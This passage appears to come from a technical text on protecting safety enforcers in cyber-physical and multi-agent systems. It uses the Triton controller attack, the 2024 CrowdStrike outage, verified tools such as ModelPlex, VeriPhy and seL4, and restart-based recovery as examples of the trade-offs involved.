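The FBI recommends putting safety controllers on an isolated network, with a one-way gateway for any data that other systems need. The controllers should be in locked cabinets, and operators should receive an alarm whenever the physical key switch is in its programming position. These precautions slow legitimate changes, because an engineer has to go to the plant and turn a key.

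### The CrowdStrike update

The company CrowdStrike caused a far larger failure by accident. Its Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it start early enough to observe malware that launches before ordinary programs, but an error in kernel code can crash the whole computer.

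CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new attack patterns in configuration files, which lets it respond to new threats without changing the code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the definition of a new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. For months this made no difference, because every pattern accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration file with a pattern that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

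Two safeguards could have prevented this. Falcon could have checked the length of the list before reading from it, but didn't. CrowdStrike also ran every file through a validation program, which approved this one because it too assumed there would be 21 values. As in the earlier cases, the check didn't match what was executed, because the validator compared the file with the written definition instead of the code that would use it.

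CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file reached enough computers to cause a worldwide outage. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online.

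CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon's code in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the configuration files. CrowdStrike stresses that these files contain data, not code, but the data determined which part of memory the kernel driver tried to read, so an error in it was as dangerous as an error in the code.

The accident shows how far one fault can spread when millions of machines run the same privileged software and receive the same update. It isn't evidence that an attacker could have taken control of these computers. CrowdStrike says the flaw let Falcon read outside the list but not write arbitrary data to memory, and that independent reviewers had examined it.

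The company has since added the missing checks and now releases configuration files in stages. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But computers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack.

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) made gradual updates a requirement for security products. It also announced a private test of a platform that would let these products run outside the kernel. A specialist quoted by CIO Dive thought the outage would probably have been much less severe if Falcon had been running outside the kernel. CrowdStrike supports the move but says Windows needs significant work before a robust security product can operate without any kernel driver.

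### One shared enforcer or one for each agent

Designers of a multi-agent system can protect one central enforcer or give each agent its own. Suppose each enforcer has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, and ten vehicles use the crossing. The table compares three arrangements. In the third, all ten enforcers share an update channel, which accounts for a tenth of the risk to each enforcer.

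| Arrangement | Chance that at least one vehicle loses protection | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| One shared enforcer | 1% | 1% |
| Ten fully independent enforcers | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| Ten copies with a shared update channel | 8.7% | 0.1% |

If every enforcer is equally likely to be compromised, a shared enforcer and separate enforcers leave the same number of vehicles unprotected on average. A shared enforcer is better if even one unprotected vehicle is unacceptable, because the designers have only one computer to defend, while separate enforcers are better if the main concern is a failure of the whole fleet. Assuming equal probabilities makes the shared enforcer look safer than it is, because attackers have more to gain from compromising it and may try harder.

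Separate copies aren't independent if they run the same code. The computers that crashed in July 2024 each had their own copy of Falcon, but they all received the same file. Designers can reduce this risk by using programs written by different teams, but they then have to pay for several designs and verify each one. It is cheaper to keep some vehicles on an older version, as long as that version has no known flaws.

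A design can also combine both arrangements. At the crossing, a roadside enforcer could decide which vehicle may enter, and a simple device in each vehicle could brake if the other vehicle is inside. Requiring both to approve a movement improves safety, because the chance that both fail to protect a given vehicle is 0.01% if their failures are independent. But it also makes stalls more likely, because either one can stop the vehicle by mistake or under an attacker's control, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2%.

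### What verified enforcers prove

A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of errors that tests might miss, but only in the part of the system it describes. Three projects show how much of a system such proofs cover.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) starts with a model, already proved safe, of the controller and the physical machine. It derives runtime checks from this model and proves that the real system will behave like the model if it passes them. For A, the first check would be the trigger formula, which allows A to accelerate only if it is at least $D$ from the line. A second check compares A's actual motion with the model. If A accelerates at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second, its speed half a second later should be 11. If the sensors measure 12, the model no longer describes the vehicle, and the system switches to its fallback. This detects a wrong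 model during operation, but it can't guarantee that the fallback will still work in a situation the model didn't cover.

A correct formula can still become an incorrect program. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof from the model to the machine code that runs on the vehicle. Mathematical models use exact numbers but computers round them, which can introduce errors, so VeriPhy calculates with upper and lower limits. If A's stopping distance lies between 12.09 and 12.11 metres, the check has to use 12.11. VeriPhy also uses a verified compiler, which addresses Anderson's concern that a compiler could insert a hidden way around the checks. The researchers tested the resulting program on robot hardware.

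Neither method stops other software on the same computer from overwriting the enforcer, but an operating system kernel such as seL4 can. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 system keeps programs from altering one another's memory without permission. A designer can then run A's neural network and its shield on the same processor, and an intruder who compromises the neural network can't change the shield. A complete proof was feasible because the kernel is so small, far smaller than the Honeywell system that Anderson's panel criticised.

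The US defence research agency DARPA funded a test of this design on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hired attackers received full control of one isolated part of the onboard computer and failed to break out of it. Their failure is consistent with the proof, although by Anderson's argument it would prove little on its own.

| System | What the proof covers | What designers still have to ensure |
|---|---|---|
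| ModelPlex | The checks follow from the safe model | Correct rule, accurate sensors, correct translation into a program |
| VeriPhy | The machine code preserves the model's safety | Correct rule, accurate sensors, working hardware, physics that stays within the model |
| seL4 | The kernel meets its specification and isolates programs | Correct configuration, working hardware, devices that can't write to memory unchecked |

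A designer could combine these tools, but their separate proofs don't automatically add up to a proof of the combined system. VeriPhy's result assumes that nothing else alters the program while it runs, and seL4 can ensure this only if it is configured correctly. None of the proofs covers an attacker who obtains the signing keys and installs a different enforcer. Engineers also have to redo at least part of the proof after each change to the enforcer, so frequent updates take a lot of work.

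*S3A*, the Simplex design hardened for security, assumes that an intruder may take over the main computer. A separate chip measures how long each step of the control program takes. Control programs normally take almost the same time in every cycle, so added malicious code changes the timing. In the researchers' tests, the chip detected an intrusion within 0.6 microseconds, and the physical system stayed safe even when the intruder had administrator rights. Malware that preserved the normal timing could escape detection, but the chip would still check the commands it sent. The safety guarantee assumes that the intruder can't alter the chip or its reference timings.

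### Updates, separate hardware and logs

A valid signature doesn't make an update safe. CrowdStrike's faulty file was genuine, so a signature check would have accepted it. Signatures also fail if an attacker can use the signing key. CISA notes that later models of the safety controllers require signed programs, but the signing credentials are on the same workstation engineers use to program the controllers. An intruder on that workstation could sign a malicious program, so CISA considers the requirement a stopgap at best.

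An attacker can also tamper with an update before the supplier signs it. The Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers compromised suppliers of industrial control systems between 2012 and 2014 and hid malware called Havex in their legitimate updates. Through this and other methods, they allegedly infected more than 17,000 devices. If a supplier signs an update that already contains malware, the signature will still be valid when customers check it.

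Designers can make such attacks harder by keeping the signing key on a computer that does nothing else and requiring two people to approve each release. They should also make the enforcer reject old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw. Operators sometimes need to go back to an old version when a new one fails, and they can still do so if this requires a separate approval at the machine itself.

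Running an enforcer on separate hardware did not keep the Triton malware out, but hard-wired rules protect the conflict monitors at American traffic signals. Hard-wiring suits junctions because the permitted combinations of lights rarely change. It is less practical for a vehicle whose braking depends on its load and tyres, because its enforcer needs new settings more often.

An enforcer's log of its own actions, like an agent's, isn't independent evidence, so operators also need a separate device that records the commands reaching the brakes and sends them to a computer that the vehicle can't alter. Many systems link log entries mathematically, so that changing an old entry invalidates those after it. This protects entries written before an attack, but a compromised enforcer can still write false ones afterward.

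Investigation records also need protection. The FBI reports that after the August 2017 attack, the intruders got into a file server again to find out how the plant was responding.

### Recovering after a compromise

Restarting a compromised enforcer may not be enough to clean it. CISA notes that Triton's changes to the controllers' software existed only in working memory, so a full reset removed them. But an intruder who still controls the workstation can reinstall the malware. Operators have to secure the workstation, replace any keys it held and restore the rule and settings from a trusted copy before they rely on the enforcer. The process or vehicle should be in a safe state throughout, because nothing is protecting it.

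The recovery tools must also work when the enforcer has failed. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within 78 minutes, but crashed computers that failed to restart could not download the correction. Microsoft has since introduced a service that can repair such machines remotely. This service becomes part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who controls it could change software on many computers at once.

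A moving vehicle can't always wait for operators to notice an attack. The design in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that even an intruder with full control needs time to push a machine into a state it can't recover from. The computer restarts regularly from a protected copy of its software. Before it reconnects to the network, it calculates how long it can safely run before the next restart and sets a timer that no software can change. If the machine is already close to danger, a backup controller first moves it to a safer state.

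Suppose A is 40 metres from the occupied crossing and moving at 10 metres per second. An intruder could make it accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A restart takes half a second, during which A rolls at constant speed. A can run for up to 1.4 seconds before the restart and still stop in time. At 20 metres, the limit is 0.3 seconds, so the computer would spend more time restarting than driving. At 15 metres, there is no time left for a restart, and the backup controller has to brake at once.

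The researchers tested their method on a laboratory model of a helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. The method suits the warehouse better, because temperatures change slowly and the computer can run for a long time between restarts. Fast machines have to slow down or keep a greater distance from danger. Restarts also don't remove the flaw that let the intruder in, so the same attack may succeed again as soon as the computer reconnects.
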